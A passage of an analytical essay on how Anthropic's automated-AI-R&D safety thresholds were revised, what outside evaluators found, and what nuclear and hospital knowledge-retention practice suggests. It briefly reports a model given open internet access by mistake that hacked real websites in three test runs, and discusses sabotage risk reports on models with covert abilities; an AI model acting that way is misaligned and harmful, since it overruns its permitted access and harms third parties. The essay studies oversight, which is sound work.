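| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | New threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Automating an entry-level researcher (R&D-4); dramatic acceleration (R&D-5) | Unclear |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Harder to cross |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace expected without AI's help | Probably easier |
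| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI helped | Harder |

The April revision answered readers who couldn't tell whether version 3.0 meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 2.2 had already settled that question by defining the acceleration in terms of effective training compute. Anthropic estimated in that version that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so two years' worth of growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold. Version 3.0 shortened this to "AI progress" and left out the measure. This is a small but fairly clear example of lost intent. Nobody seems to have decided to make the rule vaguer, and people who knew the old definition were still at the company when it happened.

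In the April version, Anthropic used a different example, in which progress without AI's help would be ninefold a year and the threshold would be 81-fold. A reader who took the example literally would conclude that the threshold had dropped from about 1,000-fold to 81-fold.

Anthropic described the April edit slightly differently in two places. On its public update page, it wrote that neither of its two clarifications significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it called the changes mostly clarifications but added that this one involved "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". The changelog description is more candid, and a successor who read only the update page would miss it.

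The July revision made the threshold stricter in two ways. Progress now has to be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest pace it has seen without that help, over at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also seem *likely* to produce even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it *could*.

The first of these can change the answer. Suppose progress once ran at 10 points a year, would have slowed to 8 without AI tools, and is 18 with them. In April, that would have counted as crossing, because 18 is 2.25 times the rate without AI tools. From July it would not, because 18 is only 1.8 times the earlier rate of 10.

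### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, explains the updated threshold. The report describes the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its leading indicators suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

METR, which had seen the unredacted version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97, which is less than 2, so Anthropic's statement was literally true. But the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it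 plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

The same day, METR published a broader study of the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

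Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the successive drafts of its prospectus record how its position moved:

- On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and stated that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- By 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had failed to notice an acceleration in time before.
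- On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress and not by what it had observed in current ones.

The day before that last filing, Anthropic had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that it hadn't met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is going. Since April, the definition has allowed for expected progress.

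### Applying the tests

Forgetting explains very little of this history. On 10 February, Anthropic accurately described what AI R&D-4 required, and it can't have forgotten that within two weeks. The main remaining explanations are motivated reinterpretation and reasoned revision, and the tests support each at different points.

We can learn almost nothing from the direction of the changes. Of the four with a clear effect, two made the rule stricter (its introduction and probably the April edit) and two made it looser. Neutral forgetting would produce an even split 37.5% of the time, compared with 5% under a motive model in which each change has a 90% chance of loosening the rule. But a simple count makes Anthropic look better than it should, because it gives the deletion of a whole threshold the same weight as an edit to a definition, and the February change was by far the biggest.

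The timing looks worse, because Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models fell short of it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, so the Opus 4.6 results can't have prompted it. But people had been expecting the difficulty for some time, and Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years.

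He admitted that he felt pressure to place models below the upper lines and to declare that the company's safeguards were on track. His admission is the best direct evidence of motive that any developer has made public.

The upper thresholds he names are AI R&D-5 and its biological counterpart. Crossing AI R&D-4, the deleted threshold, imposed a much lighter burden. Its main extra requirement was the affirmative case, and Anthropic was already writing something similar for Opus 4.6. So the company had a strong motive to avoid the consequences of AI R&D-5, which it did by turning them into recommendations, but a fairly weak motive to delete AI R&D-4.

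Outside reviewers found signs of the same optimism in February's Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. The pressure Karnofsky describes would produce an argument like this, but an ordinary hurried argument would look the same. METR (2026) noted in May that Anthropic planned changes to the public version after the criticism, which counts a little in Anthropic's favour.

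Anthropic does well on consulting the drafters. One of the people who developed the idea of such policies led the rewrite, and five weeks later the company was still correcting the wording to match what it had meant.

The revision does less well at addressing the old purpose. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, existed to make the company act before research was fully automated, and the changelog entry for version 3.0 contains no reason for removing it. Anthropic seems to have known that something was missing, because it wrote in the new policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder consequences. AI R&D-4 was certainly earlier, but it was probably not easier to measure, given how much trouble it had caused. That would have been a respectable reason for dropping it, and Anthropic could have stated it in a sentence. Version 3.4, in July, still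 included the sentence about earlier thresholds, but Anthropic had not added one.

Anthropic's strongest evidence against motivated reinterpretation is that it replaced the old requirement with something demanding. The sabotage reports continued after the requirement for them was removed. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and then a revised version dated 3 March, a week after the policy rewrite. Version 3.0 also introduced a separate rule on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which applies to models with only moderate abilities to act on their own. The August Risk Report covers this danger in more than sixty pages. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and lists eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

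This serves nearly the same purpose as the affirmative case, and it no longer depends on a model matching an entry-level researcher. But the old rule required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, while a Risk Report only has to describe the risk, whatever its level.

Mowshowitz doubts that the argument is good enough. He points out that Anthropic accidentally gave a model access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs, including three in which the model hacked real websites, and noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. He wonders whether a company that missed this would notice subtler sabotage. His criticism of the substitute's quality is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic adopted the substitute cynically.

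A motive to hide capabilities does not easily explain the November declaration. A company that wanted to avoid its threshold could have kept to the figure of 1.97 or pointed to the Mythos 5.2 assessment. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, which nobody outside the company could have forced it to do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company announced its pause in releasing new frontier models twenty days later. Anthropic had also completed one of the measures it planned for this threshold, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of its target date. It compared the system with the results of its public bug bounties.

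But the incentives had changed by November. A company gets into legal trouble for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, and investors may also like to hear that its research is speeding itself up. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accusing the company of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that self-improvement is its competitive advantage. Tegmark has long campaigned against building such systems.

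If Tegmark is right, declaring the threshold met was also convenient, and the direction test assumed the wrong incentive all along. Anyone who uses these tests has to work out who benefits from each decision at the time, and can't assume that a developer always prefers to look less dangerous. The consequences of crossing the top threshold had also changed. It could have meant a pause of years under the old policy, but under the new one it commits Anthropic mainly to its own plans for security, logging and alignment checks, and to an outside review if it redacts a lot. Karnofsky predicted that people would report capabilities more honestly once doing so had milder consequences, and the November decision is consistent with that.

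### When reasoned revision fits best

Reasoned revision is the best explanation when the people who changed a rule can be shown to have known its purpose beforehand, gave reasons that address that purpose, and kept putting money or effort into something that serves it. A self-interested motive doesn't rule this out, because most revisions of a burdensome rule will suit the company that makes them, and a convenient reason can still be correct.

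By that standard, the February rewrite as a whole was a reasoned revision, made under pressure that its main author admits to. Its removal of AI R&D-4 meets the standard less clearly. Anthropic knew the threshold's purpose and kept most of its function, but left its successors to guess why the threshold was removed.

The loss of the compute measure in version 3.0 looks like forgetting, or at least careless copying, because it made the rule vaguer without helping the company much. Anthropic corrected it within six weeks, after outsiders asked about it.

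The July revision is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's reason was that a steady overall pace wouldn't signal the runaway self-improvement that the threshold was meant to catch. That reason addresses the threshold's purpose, and an opponent can argue with it. Mowshowitz, who is quick to complain when companies loosen their rules, found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. Yet the revision raised the threshold a week before the company had to measure itself, when METR's figures put it within 2% of the threshold.

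To settle this, an outsider would need to know whether the July models would have crossed the threshold as Anthropic defined it in April, and whether the people who proposed the change had already seen the 1.97 figure. Anthropic could answer the first question by publishing the result under both definitions. METR has seen much of the private evidence, but the redactions limit what it can share.

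## How nuclear power and other high-risk industries keep and hand over knowledge

Anthropic's July revision would be easier to judge if somebody had recorded, before the argument began, what the threshold was meant to catch. Nuclear operators have worked on this problem for decades because a reactor can run for 60 years and its designers retire long before it closes. Much of their advice comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) points out that a plant can lose knowledge even when nobody retires, because different people design it and run it. AI developers have a similar split when policy staff write a threshold and engineers apply it years later.

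### Finding the knowledge at risk

The usual method comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government. Managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon the person will probably leave (the attrition factor) and one for how hard it would be to replace what they know (the position risk factor).

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position risk factor: what the person knows |
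|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and unwritten; no replacement ready; 3–5 years to train one |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but partly written down or known at other plants; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but written down or known to colleagues; 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by clear, current procedures; less than a year |
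| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common knowledge that recruits already have |

Managers multiply the two scores. A product of 20 to 25 calls for immediate action, 16 to 19 for a staffing plan, and 10 to 15 for some thought about how to fill the post. Below 10, managers only need to decide whether they want a replacement.

Suppose an analyst who looks after a plant's reactor physics software will retire next spring. Only she knows why the software makes certain assumptions, and she has never written the reasons down. She scores 5 × 5 = 25, so the plant immediately needs a plan with due dates. A maintenance planner who retires in the same month but works from up-to-date procedures scores 5 × 2 = 10, so his managers only need to look ahead to recruiting a replacement.

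If the analyst were 40 and expected to stay, she would score 1 × 5 = 5, in the lowest band, although she could accept another job next week. To address this, the IAEA recommends a plan for anyone with a position risk factor of 5, whatever the total. The bands are also cruder than they look, because the only total between 16 and 19 that two whole numbers from 1 to 5 can produce is 16.

The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as irreplaceable, so it recommends that the management team review the ratings together. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by focusing on its most admired researcher and overlooking the colleague who remembers why a policy footnote is worded oddly.

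Operators still use this kind of scoring. The 2024 *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* from Eskom, South Africa's state power company, includes a knowledge loss risk matrix with a position factor. It also covers knowledge that outside suppliers might lose.

The IAEA also recommends a check on whole teams, in which managers list the skills a unit needs and count the people who have them. In its example, a unit that runs a training simulator needs two people who understand licensing and has three. One will move in four months and another in six, leaving the unit one short. Neither is retiring, so a manager who watched only for retirements would miss the shortage. OpenAI's early heads of preparedness also moved to other work without leaving the company.

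### Interviews and overlap

For each post at high risk, managers write a retention plan that states what the critical knowledge is, who has it, how to preserve it, and by when. The plan often includes an elicitation interview, in which a trained interviewer uses a questionnaire to draw out what the expert knows. The questions cover tasks and equipment, facts about particular people, suppliers and places, and skills such as recognising patterns. Managers also have to consider how long the knowledge will stay relevant, and whether the expert wants to share it and the successor wants to learn it.

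A trained interviewer can ask about things that seem too obvious for the experts to mention, such as why OpenAI's drafters compared models with the tools of 2021.

An interviewer at an AI developer could go through a safety framework one provision at a time and ask:

- What harm did you have in mind, and who would cause it?
- Which numbers came from measurements, and which were guesses?
- What wording did the group reject, and who disagreed?
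- What evidence would persuade you to drop this rule?

A few minutes on Anthropic's phrase "systems that process model weights" might have spared Karnofsky from asking around about it six months later.

Nuclear operators give priority to recording what experts close to retirement know. Waiting that long is probably too late for someone who drafted an AI safety provision, since people tend to remember their own choices in a flattering way and the company may by then want the provision to mean something else. Interviewing drafters in the week the company adopts the provision would produce better evidence. Each drafter should be interviewed separately, because a group interview could hide a disagreement like the one over Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard.

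Interviews take up experts' time, so the IAEA also describes a quicker method. Employees fill in a questionnaire about their own tasks, colleagues review the answers, and a manager decides whether to follow up. However, people who don't realise that their knowledge is unusual are unlikely to list it.

For the most urgent posts, the IAEA recommends that the successor train on the job or shadow the outgoing expert. This works well for weekly tasks but less well for rare decisions, such as applying the highest thresholds in a safety framework. OpenAI's framework had been in force for about 32 months when the company first classified a model as Critical. A three-month overlap at a random point in that period would have had roughly a 9% chance of including the decision (3 ÷ 32).

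Reactor operators have the same difficulty with emergencies, so they practise in full-scale control room simulators. A safety team could do something similar with old cases. For example, a newcomer could decide whether a cloud company's technicians count as insiders, explain the answer, and only then read what their own company decided and why.

### An authority on the design

Recorded interviews are useful only if someone reads them before changing the plant. *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003), a short report by the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, addresses this problem. It divides responsibility for a plant's design among designers, operators and regulators. Its central idea is that each operator should have a design authority, a formally designated body that understands the design well enough to judge how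 a proposed change would affect safety.

Slides from a 2014 symposium of INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, list the duties that INSAG-19 gives to a design authority. The authority must establish, preserve and expand the design knowledge base, control drawings and calculations, manage information exchange with suppliers, and maintain the skills of its staff, partly through research.

In *Design Authority Capability* (2025), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that an operator must keep design knowledge "practically and easily available" until the plant is decommissioned. The design authority is usually made up of several people. They check each proposed modification against the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, and approve the engineering reasons for the modification. They also record operating experience that might affect the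 design. The staff who run the plant normally own the safety case, so people who want a modification for operational reasons have to convince colleagues whose job is to understand the design.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Officer, but that person can both decide what an old rule meant and propose replacing it. Anthropic could separate these jobs by having someone else write a short statement of the old rule's purpose before the officer proposes a change.

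Another of ONR's tools, which has no equivalent in AI, is a condition in British nuclear licences that requires an operator to control any change to its organization or resources that might affect safety. Under such a condition, before OpenAI rearranged its preparedness work in July 2026, it would have had to assess the effect on its institutional memory and record who would retain which knowledge.

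The design authority is hard to set up because the company that built a reactor may still own the design, and an operator with one or two plants can't employ a specialist in everything. ONR allows operators to rely on "responsible designers", outside firms with a formal duty to maintain detailed knowledge of particular systems. But the operator must still know enough to ask the right questions and understand the answers, which ONR calls being an "intelligent customer".

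### Rebuilding the reasons after Millstone

American nuclear operators learned in the 1990s how hard it is to recover design knowledge. US regulations define a plant's design basis as the functions its parts must perform and the limits designers chose for them. A safety framework tends to preserve the limits better than the functions.

George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, noticed in the early 1990s that staff at its oldest reactor routinely moved all the fuel into a storage pool during refuelling. The plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, later found wider differences between the station and the documents that described it.

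All three of Millstone's reactors had shut down by the end of March 1996. One restarted in July 1998 and another in May 1999, but the oldest never did. In December 1997 the NRC fined the operator $2.1 million, a record at the time, but the idle reactors cost the company far more.

In October 1996 the NRC wrote to operators across the country, giving them 120 days to explain under oath how they knew that their plants and procedures still matched the design basis. In 1992 it had encouraged them to check but left the work voluntary.

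To rebuild a design basis, engineers search the operator's and suppliers' files for drawings, calculations and letters. They write a document for each system that lists its functions and limits, then inspect the plant to see whether it matches. They redo any missing calculations. The IAEA warns in later guidance that this work can be costly and slow, and recommends that operators also correct whatever caused the loss so that it doesn't happen again. The NRC later studied design-basis problems at American plants, partly to find ways to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators.

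Forgetting explains only part of what happened at Millstone. The safety analysis still existed, and at least one engineer had read it. Galatis had already told his managers that the fuel practice did not match the analysis, so the practice looks more like practical drift than the result of a forgotten reason for the rule.

The repair method is also less reliable for AI policy. An engineer who recalculates how much water a pump must deliver can check the answer against physics, even if the original calculation was different. Nothing comparable can confirm what Anthropic meant by "insiders". A company that reconstructs the purpose of a policy provision will settle on the purpose that seems sensible to it now, so it has much more reason than a reactor operator to write the purpose down at the start.

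### The impurity in Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the government later dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank for a programme it began in 2000 to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

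According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency knew this would be difficult because it had kept few records of how it made the material and almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant, and consider developing a substitute.

None of these precautions went to plan. The factory started about a year late. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes. It also shelved the substitute, because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had itself warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

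In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 article on the cause from Los Alamos, the laboratory that works on the warhead. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original. The old purification step had left behind an impurity that changed the material's structure, and a later step in production depended on that change. The original makers had never recorded, tested or controlled the impurity. The new team worked out how much of it they needed and added it back.

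GAO put the cost of the Fogbank problems at $69 million:

| What the agency paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby | $24 million |

Some popular accounts give a total of $92 million because they count the substitute twice. The agency finished its first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late, and in the meantime the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads. The overrun was about 2% of the programme's estimated $3.1 billion cost.

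People disagree about how much of this to blame on lost memory. GAO mainly blamed management, noting that the new factory's delay almost exactly matched the programme's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the NNSA's answer that it "did not lose the recipe", although the agency accepted that retirements had complicated the work. The Center, which opposed using the episode to argue for new weapons facilities, thought poor planning had mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff.

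The impurity complicates all of these explanations because the experts didn't know it mattered. Even if the agency had kept every expert and a perfect record of what they knew, the record would have left out the impurity. The agency lost a working factory whose process happened to be right. Better measurements of the old batches might have given the new team a clue, but interviews probably wouldn't have.

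The drafters of a safety framework may also not know which features of a provision matter. For example, they might never have listed cooperation between departments as a purpose of Anthropic's jailbreak rule, and a successor could lose that cooperation by adopting a rule that looks better as written.

AI developers have an advantage over the makers of Fogbank because they can keep exact copies of software. Anthropic promises that its classifier guards will be at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. If it keeps those classifiers, the original attacks and a model to run them on, a successor can repeat the comparison without relying on memory. The comparison would become less informative over time, since attackers in 2030 will know tricks that nobody had tried in 2025. The archive also wouldn't preserve the habits of the people who responded when a guard failed.

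GAO's review also describes the opposite mistake, in which a requirement outlasted its purpose. While refurbishing the B61 bomb, the NNSA tested it against military requirements from the 1960s, one of which involved conditions that the armed forces no longer used. Military planners were supposed to review the requirement in 2001 and 2002, but took two more years to tell the agency that it was unnecessary and another two to change it. In the meantime, the agency spent time and money trying to develop a new material to meet it. The programme would have gone better if somebody had asked sooner whether the requirement was still needed.

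### Does a good handover prevent harm?

The best evidence comes from hospitals, where one doctor hands over patients to another at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied a method called I-PASS in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that train children's doctors. The letters stand for the parts of each handover:

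- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, or what might go wrong and what to do about it
- **S**ynthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points

The hospitals taught trainee doctors the method in a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play. Senior doctors watched handovers and gave feedback, and the hospitals built the format into their written handover documents.

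The hospitals joined in three staggered waves between January 2011 and May 2013. At each hospital, the researchers counted errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then counted errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. Nurses searched patients' records for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

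| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

That is about one fewer error for every 18 admissions. Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented hardly changed, which is reassuring because better handovers shouldn't affect it. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

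The study wasn't randomised, and none of the hospitals served as a comparison group throughout, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall in errors. Before discussing an incident, the two doctors agreed on how to classify it only about 70% of the time. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and medication errors didn't fall. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if handovers made no difference.

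A later study extended the programme to 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Outside teams coached each hospital and reviewed its results monthly, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Adverse events fell by 47%, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*, although the hospitals got much less money and administrative support than those in the original study. The measurement behind this larger figure was weaker, because the trainee doctors reported the events themselves in surveys.

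I-PASS is probably a better guide to the form of a handover than to the size of the benefit. A safety team could copy its contingency plans, which would list the circumstances in which a successor should worry about a rule, and its practice of having the receiver repeat the message back. If a new Responsible Scaling Officer explained each provision to the outgoing one, the outgoing officer could correct any misunderstanding before leaving. The size of the benefit may differ because a policy team might hand over only once a year and never find out whether it missed something, unlike doctors, who hand over every day and find out within hours.

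The evidence for nuclear programmes is much thinner. The IAEA wrote that its scoring method had "proved its usefulness", but it suggests judging a programme mainly by activity, such as the number of interviews, the quality of written reports or visits to a knowledge database. Its example of success is an operator that fulfils more than 80% of its retention plans. An operator could fulfil every plan and still lose knowledge it needed, and none of these measures would show how it would have done without a programme.

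Much stronger evidence would be hard to get. Suppose that a quarter of expert handovers lose something important and a good programme cuts this to 19%, close to the relative improvement in the hospitals. A trial would need about 750 handovers with the programme and 750 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An operator that replaced 20 experts a year would take 75 years to complete the trial. The case for the nuclear methods therefore depends mostly on common sense, the experience of people in the industry, and the cost of failures such as Fogbank.

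### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers could copy the nuclear methods at low cost because their drafting groups are small. If eight people drafted a framework and each interview took eight hours of staff time, including the write-up, a developer could record all their reasons in 64 hours. Those hours would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

AI developers would need to change the scoring because their researchers leave without much warning, whereas nuclear operators can often predict when an expert will retire. If 20% of staff leave each year, the typical person will be gone in about three years, which gives an attrition factor of 3. A drafter with unique, unwritten knowledge would then score 3 × 5 = 15 and miss the urgent category, despite a 36% chance of leaving within two years. Developers should make a plan for everyone with a position risk factor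 of 5, regardless of their attrition factor.

A reactor's basic design hardly changes in 60 years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in less than five months. A file of interviews from 2023 would already describe several rules that no longer exist. Each provision therefore needs a short statement of purpose beside it, which staff must update whenever they change the wording. OpenAI's 2023 rationales came close to this, but the company later reworded its hacking threshold without properly updating the explanation.

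A full design review of every edit would have delayed Anthropic's useful correction of its research threshold in April. A reasonable rule would require one only when a change moves a threshold, weakens a safeguard or removes a provision.

After Millstone, the NRC made all American reactor operators account for their design basis at the same time, which it could do because reactors need a licence. No AI regulator does the same. The EU's AI Office can request documents from a developer, but it can't obtain reasons that nobody wrote down.

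Organisations can preserve knowledge even when it must stay secret. Nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, keep archives for people with clearance. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a division that acts as the "information backbone" of its weapons programmes, and a research centre that preserves knowledge for them. An AI developer could likewise keep its biological threat models in a restricted archive, provided that the drafters' successors have access.

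Commercial secrecy stops companies from learning from each other. American reactor operators have shared lessons through an industry institute since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, partly because an accident at one plant hurts the whole industry. AI developers have the same interest in preventing a disaster, but they also compete to build better models, so Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative.

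### Keeping some of the memory outside

An outside organization can remember the intent behind a provision after the company has forgotten it, and can object when forgetting it would suit the company. METR is the obvious candidate for this role because it helped write the first version of Anthropic's policy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

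Sharing the reasons for a provision with an outside group makes them less likely to be lost. Under the assumptions used earlier for a developer's own staff, six colleagues who sometimes leave as a group have about a 15% chance of all being gone after three years. If an outside group of six had the same chance, the chance of losing both groups would be about 2% (0.15 × 0.15). This assumes that the two groups' departures are unrelated, which may be too optimistic in a small field where people often move between the same few organizations.

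ONR explains that at British defence sites, the design authority for submarine reactors and nuclear warheads is separate from the organization that holds the site licence. The licence holder has to cooperate with it intelligently. A separate body can maintain detailed knowledge while the site operator's staff come and go, but the operator still has to understand enough to recognise when it needs to ask. Similarly, if Anthropic's staff forgot why a provision existed, they might not think to consult METR before changing it.

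METR's staff are evaluators, and nobody has publicly given them the job of keeping track of the reasons for Anthropic's provisions. Someone who studies whether the current models are dangerous could spend a year inside the company without asking what a footnote from 2025 was meant to do. METR's staff will also leave, and an examiner who stays for many years may come to see things as the company does. Bank regulators rotate their examiners for this reason, but they lose some institutional memory each time.

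Access is the other weak point. Bank examiners have legal powers, but METR's staff are inside Anthropic because the company invited them. Anthropic could withdraw the invitation just when their memory became inconvenient. METR might then know why a change was wrong but be unable to publish the evidence.

METR helped invent these policies, so its people know from experience what such a policy was supposed to do. But they could easily mistake their own view of the idea for Anthropic's intent. A document from the time would be a useful check on both organizations' memories.

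Each time an AI developer adopts or changes a safety provision, it could deposit a confidential statement of the provision's purpose with an outside body. If the developer later proposed to weaken or remove the provision, the body would compare the statement with the developer's account of the original purpose and publish whether the two matched. Sensitive details would stay private, and the developer could still change its mind. The drafters could still write something vague, so the body would have to read each statement when it arrived and return any that an outsider couldn't use.
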